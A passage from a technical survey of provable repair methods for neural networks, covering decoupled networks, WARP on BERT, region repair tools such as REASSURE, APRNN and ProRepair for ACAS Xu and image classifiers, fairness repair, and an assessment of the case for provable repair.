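and suppose the output at x = 0.5 must stay at −0.5, while the output at x = 0.75 must lie between −0.6 and −0.5. Raising w to 1.6 in the ordinary network does this, since the outputs are then −0.5 and −0.55. In the decoupled network, the neuron that w feeds stays off at both inputs, so w has no effect on either. The only other usable weight is the one inside −ReLU(x). Call it v. The two outputs are −0.5v and −0.75v, and the first requirement forces v = 1, which leaves the output at 0.75 unchanged. The linear program correctly reports that it has no solution, and yet an ordinary repair exists.

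The smallest change also need not be unique. Suppose the only requirement is that the output at x = 1.5 lie between −0.2 and 0. The smallest total change to the weights that achieves this is 8/15, or about 0.53. The solver can add all of it to w, which leaves the output unchanged for every x between 0 and 1. It can also subtract all of it from v, which moves the output at 0.75 from −0.75 to −0.35. Both repairs are provably minimal, but the second changes the output for many more inputs. The solver could return either one unless the engineer adds constraints to preserve the outputs at particular inputs.

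### The jump at the border

Decoupling keeps the borders between linear regions in place, but the output may no longer be continuous across them. The table compares two ways of raising w from 1 to 1.6 in the one-input network.

| Input x | Original output | w = 1.6 in an ordinary network | w = 1.6 in the value copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.75 |
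| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both repairs correct the output at x = 1.5. The decoupled repair doesn't change the output at x = 0.75, because the activation copy still uses w = 1 and keeps the neuron off up to x = 1. In the decoupled network, a zero derivative with respect to w at x = 0.75 therefore means that no change to w, however large, affects the output there.

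At x = 1, however, the output jumps from −1 to −0.4. In an ordinary network, a neuron switches on when its sum is zero, so its output grows gradually from zero. In the repaired network, the activation copy switches the neuron on when the value copy's sum is already 1.6 × 1 − 1 = 0.6, so the neuron's output jumps from 0 to 0.6.

In a classifier, such a jump could change the label of a picture after an alteration too small to see. Labels in an ordinary network also change abruptly at the boundary between two classes, but the scores get close first, so a large gap between them offers some protection. Even a large gap may not protect an input beside a jump. People certify robustness using limits on how fast the output can change, but no finite limit holds across a jump. The proof for the repair set does not cover inputs beside the border unless the engineer lists them.

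The two copies also make the network a little slower, and software written for ordinary networks may not work with it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that keeps the original architecture. The jump also disappears when the repair changes only a linear output layer. No neuron switches on or off after that layer, so the activation copy isn't needed and the result is an ordinary network. With tanh there is no jump either, because the tangent's slope changes smoothly with the input.

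### SqueezeNet and the choice of layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, the image classifier that got 18.6% of the difficult photographs right. They used repair sets of 100, 200, 400 and 752 photographs and ran the linear program on each of ten layers separately. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights, using two settings, until the network got the whole repair set right. Both approaches reached 100% efficacy on every repair set. The table shows the drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs, in percentage points.

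| Photographs in repair set | Provable repair, best layer | Provable repair, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

With 752 photographs, the best provable repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best of seven layers using the same ordinary photographs on which they measured this drawdown, which makes the provable repair result look somewhat better than it should. But that choice is unlikely to explain the whole gap of at least eight points, or about 40 photographs.

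Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the guarantee of a minimal change for the low drawdown. The results for the worst layer cast doubt on this explanation. Those repairs were also the smallest possible for their layer, yet one reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.6% to about 35%. The damage depended mainly on which layer was repaired. Repairs to later layers consistently did less damage, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest trying those first. Fine-tuning changed all the layers at once, so some of its extra drawdown may come from changes to the early ones.

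For the full repair set, the program found repairs in seven of the ten layers, and the solver ran out of time on one. The program proved that the other two layers had no decoupled repair, so an engineer can stop looking for one there.

The best repair took eight and a half minutes, while the two fine-tuning runs took 82 and 153 minutes. But an owner can't know in advance which layer will give the best repair, and trying all ten took over four hours in sequence, or about an hour and a half in parallel.

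The proof of correctness adds little in this experiment, because running the fine-tuned network on all 752 photographs is just as conclusive. The linear program's advantages here are that it has no learning rate to tune, gives a definite answer when a layer can't be repaired, and did less damage in the better layers.

### The last layer of a vision transformer

Transformers have many more weights and more complicated layers, so provable methods have mostly repaired only the end of the network, where repair is a linear problem even without a second copy of it. Nawas, Tao and Thakur present PRoViT in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024). It guarantees the right label for every image in a repair set and leaves the architecture unchanged. According to Ishimoto and colleagues, it changes only the final layer.

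The final layer receives a list of features h for each image and computes a score for class k as wₖ · h + bₖ. The earlier layers do not change, so h is fixed, and each requirement is linear in the unknown weights:

(wₖ − wⱼ) · h + bₖ − bⱼ > 0 for every class j other than the right class k.

This repair has no jumps and needs no approximation, but it cannot separate images that the earlier layers have mixed together. Suppose the features of a cat picture are exactly halfway between those of two dog pictures. If the dog score is higher than the cat score on both dog pictures, averaging the two inequalities shows that it is also higher on the cat picture, so no final layer can classify all three correctly. Such conflicts become more likely as an engineer lists more images.

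One variant of PRoViT fine-tunes the network for a single pass before solving the linear program. The program then minimizes the change from the fine-tuned weights, so the total change from the original network is generally not minimal. Yet in Ishimoto and colleagues' tests, this variant broke fewer correct answers on average than the linear program alone, and this also held on the 13 benchmarks where both finished. This is further evidence that minimizing the weight change only weakly protects a network's other answers.

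Those tests applied PRoViT to the feed-forward part of the last block, which has about 4.7 million weights, but PRoViT was built for the final layer. In a model with the same width and 200 classes, that layer has only about 154,000 weights. The timeouts reported earlier may therefore be weak evidence of how PRoViT performs on the final layer.

### One layer deeper, by approximation

A text classifier with two classes and 768 features has an even smaller final layer, with 1,536 weights, so a few hundred requirements could easily conflict. The April 2026 paper *WARP* therefore repairs the layer just before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. An activation function follows that layer, so coupling returns. *WARP* keeps the ordinary architecture and replaces the exact output with an approximation.

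It works with the gap, which is the score of the right label minus the highest other score. A positive gap means a correct answer. For a small change to the weights,

new gap ≈ old gap + a · β,

where β lists the unknown changes and a contains the derivatives of the gap at the current weights. To keep the problem small, WARP allows only changes of rank two. Each round then solves

minimise (ρ/2) ‖β‖² + λ (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

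subject to

gapᵢ + aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for each input i in the repair set,

gapₚ + aₚ · β ≥ 0.3 for each input p in the preservation set,

and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which solvers also handle efficiently. The variable ξᵢ lets a round fall short on a listed error in exchange for a penalty, and λ sets the size of that penalty. After each round, WARP recomputes the derivatives at the new weights and solves again. It stops when every input in the repair set has a true gap of at least 1, which took four to six rounds in the main tests.

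The procedure can fail. With rank-one changes, the program for one of the four models had no solution, and the resulting network got only 1.2% of general inputs right.

The theorem about the preservation set is weaker than the guarantee for the repair set. It assumes that the straight-line estimate of the gap is accurate, but the estimate ignores terms that grow with the square of the weight change or faster. With ReLU, the estimate is exact until a neuron switches on or off, and then it can be badly wrong. In the one-input network, the output at 0.75 has a derivative of zero at w = 1, so an approximate constraint meant to keep that output below −0.7 would allow the repair that breaks this limit. Another round would reveal the violation, but a procedure that stops as soon as the repair set is correct would not run one.

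*WARP* reports a check of the true gaps after the repair. In the two models for sentiment analysis, 798 and 786 of the 800 preserved sentences had the required gap of 0.3, and the others fell slightly short but kept the right label. In the two models for the other task, all 200 had the required gap. The approximation therefore did little harm in these tests. The owner of a new network has to run the same check to establish that the listed answers survived.

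### What happened to unlisted sentences

*WARP* tests the method on DistilBERT and BERT, two fairly small language models. The tasks are to judge whether a review is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The repair sets contain sentences altered to mislead a classifier, for example through small changes of wording. The table gives the results for DistilBERT on SST-2, with 108 sentences to repair and 800 to preserve.

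| Method | Repair set | Preservation set | General accuracy | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| LoRA on the same layer | 75.9% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 100% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| WARP | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |

WARP got both lists entirely right, as guaranteed, but had the lowest general accuracy of the four. LoRA lost less than a point of general accuracy but left a quarter of the repair set wrong. On the other three models, WARP's general accuracy was also 5 to 14 points below LoRA's, and LoRA corrected 45.5% to 91.9% of the repair set.

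WARP scored 12.3 points higher than LoRA on unseen attacks but 6.1 points lower on general reviews. By these figures, an owner would get more right answers overall from WARP only if at least a third of the inputs resembled the attacks.

General accuracy is measured on 2,000 reviews, all of which the network got right just before the repair. A figure of 91.4% therefore means that the repair broke 172 correct answers, and there were no wrong answers it could fix to offset them. Before the repair, WARP fine-tunes the layer for up to 30 steps on eight examples, so that small weight changes have a larger effect on the gap, and treats the result as the network to preserve. The fine-tuned network and the original disagree on about 2% of the preservation set, or 15 sentences. Any correct answers lost through fine-tuning would not count as damage.

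The size of the preservation set made a very large difference:

| Sentences to preserve | General accuracy | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With no sentences to preserve, general accuracy fell to 0.8%. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two labels, so the repaired network must have reversed nearly all its answers. This is a valid solution to the problem as stated, because the original network had mislabeled every sentence in the repair set, and reversing every answer corrects them all.

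It also explains the score of 79.5% on unseen attacks, the highest in the table. The adjusted network got 20.9% of these attacks right before the repair, so a network that always gave the opposite answer would score 79.1%. BERT shows the same pattern on this task. A high score on attacks is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about them from the repair, unless general accuracy also stays high.

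General accuracy rises steadily as the repair has to preserve more sentences, but with 2,400 it was still below the 97.5% that LoRA achieved with 800. Accuracy falls as the number of repairs grows. With 800 sentences to preserve, it was 97.9% after ten repairs, 93.2% after 50 and 91.4% after all 108.

WARP's third guarantee extends beyond single points. For each repaired sentence, it computes a distance

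ε = gap / (2 ‖W‖ ‖W_c‖),

where W is the repaired layer and W_c the final one. The label cannot change if the input to the repaired layer moves by less than ε. This input is a list of 768 numbers that the earlier layers compute from the sentence, so the certificate does not say which changes of wording are safe. It is also very cautious. In random trials, labels typically began to change at about 25 times the certified distance in DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times in BERT. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the typical unseen attack was 37 times the certified distance from the nearest repaired sentence, and only five of the 1,207 attacks came within 20 times. Almost none of the attacks that the owner wants to stop can therefore fall inside a region where the label is proved correct.

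## Repairs proved correct on whole regions of inputs

A safety requirement usually covers infinitely many inputs, such as every position of an intruding aircraft within certain limits, so a list of corrected points can't include them all. Some methods can still prove a repair correct throughout such a region. Earlier methods find a finite set of points where correct outputs guarantee correct outputs everywhere else in the region. More recent ones compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region.

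### Why the corners are enough

Every linear region of a ReLU network is a polytope, provided the inputs are bounded. Any point x in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners v₁ to vₖ:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ,

where no λ is negative and they add up to 1. The network applies one linear formula throughout the region, so its output at x is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners:

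f(x) = λ₁f(v₁) + … + λₖf(vₖ).

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If the allowed outputs form a convex set and the output at every corner is allowed, then f(x) is also allowed.

In Fu and Li's toy network, the region where both neurons are on has corners at (0.2, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The outputs at these corners are 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so only the output at (1, 1) exceeds the allowed maximum of 2. A new linear formula that gives values between 0 and 2 at all four corners is correct at every point in the region.

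Sotoudeh and Thakur use this fact to turn region repair into point repair. Their algorithm cuts the specified region along the borders of the network's linear regions, lists the corners of the pieces, and passes them to the linear program used for point repair. The list stays valid during the repair because repairing a decoupled network doesn't move the borders.

Suppose the earlier one-input network must keep y between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this interval in two. The algorithm lists the points 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 listed twice because a decoupled network's output can jump there and must be within the bounds on both sides. The original outputs are −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at the other points. Lowering the weight v inside −ReLU(x) from 1 to 0.8 changes the outputs to −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 on both sides of 1, and −0.7 at 1.5, so the whole interval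 is now correct. No other value of v works, since the upper bound on y at 0.5 requires v ≥ 0.8 and the lower bound just to the left of 1 requires v ≤ 0.8.

The guarantees of point repair, including those about the smallest change and about impossibility, therefore extend to the whole region.

### Too many corners

A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, which is 32 for five inputs, 65,536 for 16, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The borders between linear regions inside the box add more corners, and the number of regions also rises steeply with the number of inputs.

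Sotoudeh and Thakur's software could therefore list the regions only along lines and on flat slices, at least for networks of realistic size. The foggy digits described earlier fit within this limit because each specification was a line between two pictures. Aircraft safety properties usually cover more than two dimensions.

### Ten slices of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses a set of small neural networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment used one of these networks, N₂,₉, which takes five numbers describing the encounter and gives one of five advisories. It violated a safety property that allows only two of the advisories in certain situations. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not repair the network over the property's full five-dimensional region, so they picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

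Allowing either of two advisories caused another difficulty, because "A or B" is not a convex requirement. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a stricter requirement that, at each corner, the network give whichever of the two advisories it had originally scored higher. This guarantees an allowed advisory throughout a region only if the same one is chosen at all its corners. Suppose the scores for A, B and a forbidden advisory C are 5, 0 and 4 at one corner and 0, 5 and 4 at another. Both corners are correct, but halfway between them the scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 4, so the network gives C. Splitting each region where the scores for A and B are equal would prevent this, but Sotoudeh and Thakur don't mention doing so in their description of the experiment.

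The repair covered more than 150,000 corners and took 21 seconds. It changed only the last layer, because the linear program showed that no other layer had a decoupled repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the repaired network met the property on all ten slices and made no errors on the 5,466 sampled points it had handled correctly before. Fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of those points and added errors among its own repair points.

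The provable repair left 290 of the 5,466 violations outside the repair set uncorrected, and fine-tuning left 216. The cautious version of fine-tuning, which changes one layer and stops early, corrected all 5,466 when applied to either of the last two layers, with drawdown below one percent. But it left between 10 and 50 errors on the sampled repair points, depending on the layer, compared with three for the original network.

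The 290 remaining violations show that the repaired network still broke the full property. A flat slice has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen encounter has zero probability of falling on any of the ten slices. The proof also does not cover the network's old behaviour. The linear program minimises the change to the weights, which protects other answers only indirectly. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested 5,466 points and found no breakages. By the rule of three, the break rate is below about 0.055%, with 95% confidence, for points sampled in the same way.

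### A patch that switches off elsewhere

REASSURE, Fu and Li's tool, leaves the original weights alone and adds a patch network that is active only in and around the faulty region. For a region A defined by n inequalities aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ, it works as follows:

1. Find a linear formula p(x) such that f(x) + p(x) is allowed everywhere in A, and make the largest value of |p(x)| in A as small as possible. This is a linear program, and a reformulation avoids listing the corners.
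2. Build a support network g that outputs 1 in A and falls to 0 just outside it. For one inequality, let z = bᵢ − aᵢ · x. The expression ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz) equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 once x breaks it by 1/γ or more. Adding these expressions for all n inequalities, subtracting n − 1 and applying ReLU gives g.
3. Add to the network's output the patch

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g(x) − K),

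where K is at least as large as |p(x)| anywhere in the input space.

In A, g equals 1, so the patch is ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so the patch adds exactly zero. Where g is between 0 and 1, the patch fades out continuously, so the repaired network doesn't have the jumps that a decoupled network has.

For the toy network, Fu and Li give the formula p = −½x₁ − ½x₂. It lowers the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 2 as intended, but it also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. That is below the allowed minimum, so the printed formula violates the example's specification. The formula p = 0.25 − 1.25x₁ works. The outputs at the corners are then 0, 1, 2 and 1.125, and the largest change is still 1. At (0, 1), outside the region, the output remains 1, whereas multiplying the whole network's output by 2/3 had lowered it to 0.67. However,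 the patch does change correct outputs inside the region, such as the one at (1, 0), which falls from 2 to 1.

Fu and Li prove that if γ is large enough, the output stays the same on every linear region that does not touch A. Because such a region is closed, bounded and separate from A, there is a positive number m such that every point in the region breaks at least one of A's inequalities by m or more. If 1/γ is no larger than m, then g is 0 throughout the region and the patch adds nothing. The network has finitely many regions, so some value of γ is large enough for all of them. Fu and Li also prove that a neighbouring region that met the specification will still meet it, although outputs near the shared border may change.

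REASSURE thus has a proof of preservation for inputs that nobody listed, which the point-repair methods lack. But the theorem shows only that a suitable γ exists. Fu and Li leave calculating a sufficient value to future work, so an engineer who sets γ to 10 does not know whether the guarantee applies to the resulting network.

In a test on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE took about 2.5 seconds to repair all 87 linear regions that violated a property. None of the 79 correct regions checked became incorrect, and accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. The decoupled method also repaired all 87 regions, but accuracy fell to 85.6%.

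The patches can become very large. In Tao and colleagues' tests, patching 500 regions increased a digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute. Removing unnecessary inequalities can make the patches much smaller. Fu and Li did this for the three-input network and added only 66 parameters per region on average.

Tao and colleagues, who developed a competing tool, also found cases in which REASSURE returns an incorrect network. If two faulty points in the same linear region need outputs that no single patch can provide, REASSURE does not detect the conflict. They found similar problems where regions with different requirements overlap or meet.

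### Moving the borders out of the way

Tao and colleagues' tool APRNN changes only a network's weights and biases and keeps its architecture. The borders between the network's linear regions can therefore move during a repair, so correcting a region's corners no longer guarantees that the whole region is correct. In one of their examples, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Correcting only the endpoints gives 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.532 at x = 2, because a neuron switches on at that point and changes the output's slope.

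APRNN first moves the bend to x = 3, the end of the interval, by changing the neuron's weight from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25. A second step adjusts the output layer until the endpoints give 0.1 and 0.4. The network is now linear over the whole interval, so every point between the endpoints is correct too.

APRNN picks a reference point for each polytope and requires every corner to have the same activation pattern as that point. Every point in the polytope then has that pattern too. In the first layer, each neuron's sum is linear across the polytope, so a sum that is positive at every corner is positive throughout, and the same holds for negative sums. The first layer's output is then also linear, and the argument repeats for the next layer. These requirements and the specification form a linear program as long as no unknown weight multiplies another. APRNN therefore changes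 the weights of one layer at a time, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones.

Requiring one pattern across a large region is so restrictive that APRNN may find no repair even when one exists. Tao and colleagues reduce this problem by cutting the input space into small pieces. For N₂,₉, the network that Sotoudeh and Thakur had repaired on ten slices, they divided the input regions of five safety properties into 27,600 five-dimensional pieces. APRNN repaired all of them in 102 seconds. The new network provably satisfies all five properties over their full input regions, which is a far stronger guarantee than the earlier one for ten slices.

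APRNN minimises both the change in the parameters and the change in the outputs at the corners, but it does not prove that the network's other answers stay the same. The result for the five properties does not include a measure of how many other advisories changed. In a related test on 24 small boxes, the repair corrected all 169,625 sampled violations outside the boxes. It also introduced about 1.7 million new violations, 0.60% of the roughly 284 million points that had previously satisfied the properties.

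The number of corners depends on the region's shape as well as its dimension. Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy pictures of the digit 8 to seven angles and required the network to label every blend of the seven versions as "8". Each region lies in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, but has only seven corners. The repair took 59 seconds. A blend of two rotated pictures looks like a double exposure rather than a picture rotated halfway between them. On the same five pictures rotated in steps of one degree, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%. The proof does not guarantee this accuracy, which was measured by testing.

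APRNN is less convenient for boxes. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to repair digit classifiers on boxes in which up to 16 pixels could vary. Repairing a single 16-pixel box required a linear program with over a billion coefficients, more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. Of 20 attempts, one failed because the linear program had no solution and another because it ran out of memory. The worst successful repair lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

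### Bounds instead of corners

Bound propagation, the kind of calculation that VeRe uses to rank neurons, avoids the corners altogether by carrying limits through the network layer by layer. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a small network that is equivalent to

y = 1 − 0.1 ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Each sum lies between −6 and 14, so each ReLU outputs at most 14, and y is at least 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. This bound is sound but loose. One ReLU outputs 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1, and the true minimum of y is −0.6.

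A verifier can tighten the bound by tracking how the neurons depend on the inputs. Each ReLU here is at most 0.7(z + 6), where z is its sum. Adding the two expressions cancels the x₂ terms and improves the bound to −0.96. Splitting the region at x₂ = 0 also helps. If x₂ is at least 0, the second sum is at most 8, so the simple calculation gives −1.2 instead of −1.8. By symmetry, the other half has the same bound.

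ProRepair, the tool that Ma and colleagues propose as an improvement on APRNN, combines bounds, splitting and gradient descent. It divides the network into early layers, which compute features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. The preimage of the allowed outputs is the set of features for which the later layers give an allowed output. An exact calculation of this set is impractical, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

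1. Calculate bounds on the outputs over each box of inputs in the specification. Use the bounds to pick the input that looks worst, and run the network on it to see if it is a real violation.
2. For each violation, draw a small box around its features. If the bounds do not show that every point in the box gives an allowed output, move the centre to the point in the box that looks best, and repeat.
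3. Train the early layers to pull each violation's features towards the centre of its safe box, until the network gives allowed outputs for all the violations found.
4. Calculate the bounds over every input box again. If they prove the specification for all of them, return the network. Otherwise, halve each box that failed and go back to step 1.

ProRepair halves a box along the input whose range multiplied by its estimated influence on the output is largest. It aborts if there are more than 10,000 boxes.

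The repair step is a heuristic because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to succeed. The proof comes from the last step, which applies to the finished network and doesn't depend on how the weights changed. ProRepair is therefore sound, but it may fail even when a repair exists. The method also works with smooth activation functions, because a verifier can bound those too.

### All 36 aircraft networks

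Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated the same safety property. For hard cases, they supplemented the bounds with a complete verifier, which can settle any case given enough time. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, whereas APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair took 4.4 seconds on average and finished with 22 to 445 boxes per network.

The gap between the tools may be smaller than it appears from these counts. Ma and colleagues list N₂,₉ as a failure for APRNN, although Tao and colleagues had used it to repair that network for five properties at once. The difference may well come from the splitting, since APRNN received slightly more than 500 pieces in the new comparison and 27,600 in the earlier test. ProRepair still has a clear practical advantage, because it decides where to split during the repair and needs far fewer pieces.

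A success in this comparison means only that the repaired network meets the property, so a network that always gave the same permitted advisory would also count. The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, and Ma and colleagues report the number of boxes instead of the change in accuracy.

For image classifiers, they did measure the damage. On the boxes of up to 16 pixels that APRNN struggled with, ProRepair took less than a second and kept accuracy steady. It can also handle larger boxes. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in all 50 attempts when 20 or 40 of an image's input values could vary, and in 41 of 50 when 160 could. It succeeded in 49 of 50 when all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by up to 0.001. Preservation is measured but not guaranteed, because the training in step 3 pulls faulty features towards safe boxes using a loss that has no term for answers that should stay the same.

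### Alternating repair and verification

ProRepair is an elaborate form of counterexample-guided repair, which alternates between verifying a network and repairing it. Goldberger and colleagues used this loop in their unfinished attempt to repair an aircraft network. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation remains, so any network it returns is correct on the whole region. The repair step can use any repair method, including fine-tuning, and whether the network keeps its old answers depends on that method.

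The loop of verification and repair may never end. Suppose a model computes y = wx, with w = 2, and y must not exceed 1 for any x from 0 to 1. If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the smallest repair sets w to 1 and the loop ends. But many verifiers return the first violation they find. If that is x = 3/4, the smallest repair sets w to 4/3. The next violation may be 7/8, which gives w = 8/7, and then 15/16, which gives w = 16/15. The weight approaches 1 without reaching it, so every version of the model violates the specification.

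A small margin solves the problem in this example. If each repair lowers y to 0.99 at the violating input, the next violating input must be more than 1% larger than the last. Since x cannot exceed 1, the loop has to stop.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study whether the repair loop always stops. They prove that it does for some simpler models, such as linear regression, and show that it need not in a more general setting. They leave the question open for neural networks. In their experiments, common verifiers worked well despite the unfavourable theory. It is therefore reasonable to try the loop with a time limit, but running out of time proves neither that the latest network is correct nor that a repair is impossible.

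### Solving for weights through the bounds

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids the loop. Ordinary bound propagation computes numerical bounds from fixed weights, but this method leaves some weights unknown and expresses the bounds in terms of them. A linear programming solver can then search for weights whose bounds meet the specification.

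A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it computes ReLU(wx + b) for x between −1 and 2, and both w and b are unknown. Introduce a further unknown t with three constraints:

t ≥ 0, t ≥ −w + b and t ≥ 2w + b.

The sum wx + b is largest at one end of the range, so t is at least as large as the neuron's output for every x in the range, whatever values the solver picks for w and b. All three constraints are linear. The neuron may switch on or off within the region, whereas APRNN has to keep every neuron's state constant across a whole piece.

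Tao and Thakur's tool edited networks from the annual verification competition to satisfy properties that the networks had violated, taking at most 45 seconds for each network. They also used it on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model. The linear program minimises the change in the weights, which is again meant to preserve the network's other behaviour but doesn't prove that it is preserved. Because the bounds are approximate, the program may also have no solution even when a repair exists.

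*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PatchPro, a tool for repairing local robustness, which requires that altering an image by less than a set amount does not change its label. PatchPro adds patch modules to the network, each trained for the neighbourhood of one image, and uses a verifier to prove the label correct throughout that neighbourhood. In the paper's tests on several image datasets, it succeeded in every case. For images outside the repaired neighbourhoods, a heuristic decides which patch to use. Robustness there, and accuracy on ordinary images, are measured rather than proved.

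### Proving that a network treats similar people alike

The same techniques can repair unfair decisions. Ma and colleagues call a decision fair if it is the same for all similar people. Two people are similar if they differ in a protected attribute, such as gender or age, and are the same or nearly the same in everything else. The people similar to a given person form a region of inputs, and a sampling method such as CARE can check only some of them.

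In the small network above, suppose that x₁ is the protected attribute and that people with y ≥ 0 get a loan. A person at (4, 0) scores 0.2 and gets a loan, while a similar person at (8, 1) scores −0.6 and doesn't. Raising the constant in the formula by 0.6 would give everyone in the region a loan. A tool using the tighter bound would raise it by 0.96, and one using the simple bound would raise it by 1.8. Loose bounds still lead to correct repairs, but the repairs are larger than necessary and may change more decisions elsewhere.

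The tool PROF repairs a network in two stages. It first trains the early layers to shrink the range of features across each group of similar people, which usually reduces unfairness but does not guarantee fairness. It then uses the tighter kind of bound to write the fairness requirement as a mixed-integer linear program, whose solution gives new weights for the last layer. With these weights, the network provably treats everyone in each repaired group alike.

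On four standard datasets, PROF reduced unfairness by 95.93% across the full data and 93.16% across the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. The introduction describes PROF's figures as averages, but the abstract gives "up to" 95.93%. The proof covers only the groups around the people in the repair set, so these wider reductions were measured rather than proved, and some unfair decisions remained.

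PROF does not guarantee that correct decisions stay correct. A network that refused everyone a loan would be fair by this definition. To guard against this, PROF also minimises an ordinary training loss on a small sample of the original data during the first stage. This loss encourages the network to keep its correct decisions but does not limit how many may change.

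## How well the argument for provable repair holds up

The argument for provable repair has four premises:

1. Some uses need a behaviour to hold on every relevant input.
2. Heuristic repair cannot establish that it does.
3. Provable repair can, if the behaviour has a formal specification.
4. The cost in accuracy, computing and model size is acceptable.

If all four premises hold for a particular use, its engineers should apparently prefer provable repair. But each premise has exceptions, and heuristic repair can establish more than premise 2 allows.

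### When a low failure rate is not enough

Engineers rarely demand perfection. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade, without anyone having to prove that no bridge would ever fall. A regulator could likewise accept a neural network with a low enough failure rate, which tests can estimate.

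However, very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of doing the same. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate could become invalid if human drivers grew more aggressive around autonomous cars.

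The average failure rate hardly matters if someone is looking for failures. With its output multiplied by 0.67, the toy network fails only in a tiny corner of the square, but an attacker can make it fail by entering (1, 1). Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Premise 1 is therefore true where attackers choose the inputs, or where one failure would be disastrous and tests can't show that the failure rate is low enough, but not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

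### A finite list needs no theorem

The SqueezeNet tests showed that, for a finite list of inputs, running the repaired network is as conclusive as a proof. It is better evidence in one respect, because a run on the machine where the network will be used includes that machine's rounding errors, while the linear program's proof assumes exact arithmetic.

Proof by construction still has one clear advantage on a finite list of inputs, because it can show when no repair of the permitted kind exists. It can also find the smallest weight change, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's method does, but keeping the change small only weakly protects the network's other answers.

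Some provable methods rely on the same check as a heuristic one. Given a finite list of inputs, ProRepair trains a network's early layers until the network gets every input right, which ordinary fine-tuning can also do. Ma and colleagues tested it on 24 image classifiers with backdoors, giving it 50 images that triggered the backdoor in each. ProRepair corrected all 50 images for every classifier. I-REPAIR, a heuristic tool, did so for one classifier, and SEAM, which tries to make the network forget the backdoor, did so for none. The result favours ProRepair as a method, but an engineer would have seen the other tools' failures by running the repaired networks on the 50 images.

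### Verifying a heuristic repair afterwards

Running a network can't show that it meets a specification covering infinitely many inputs. But engineers can repair the network by any method they like and then give it to a verifier. The verifier's proof depends only on the final weights, so it holds even if a heuristic found them. Premise 2 is therefore true only of heuristic repairs that nobody verifies.

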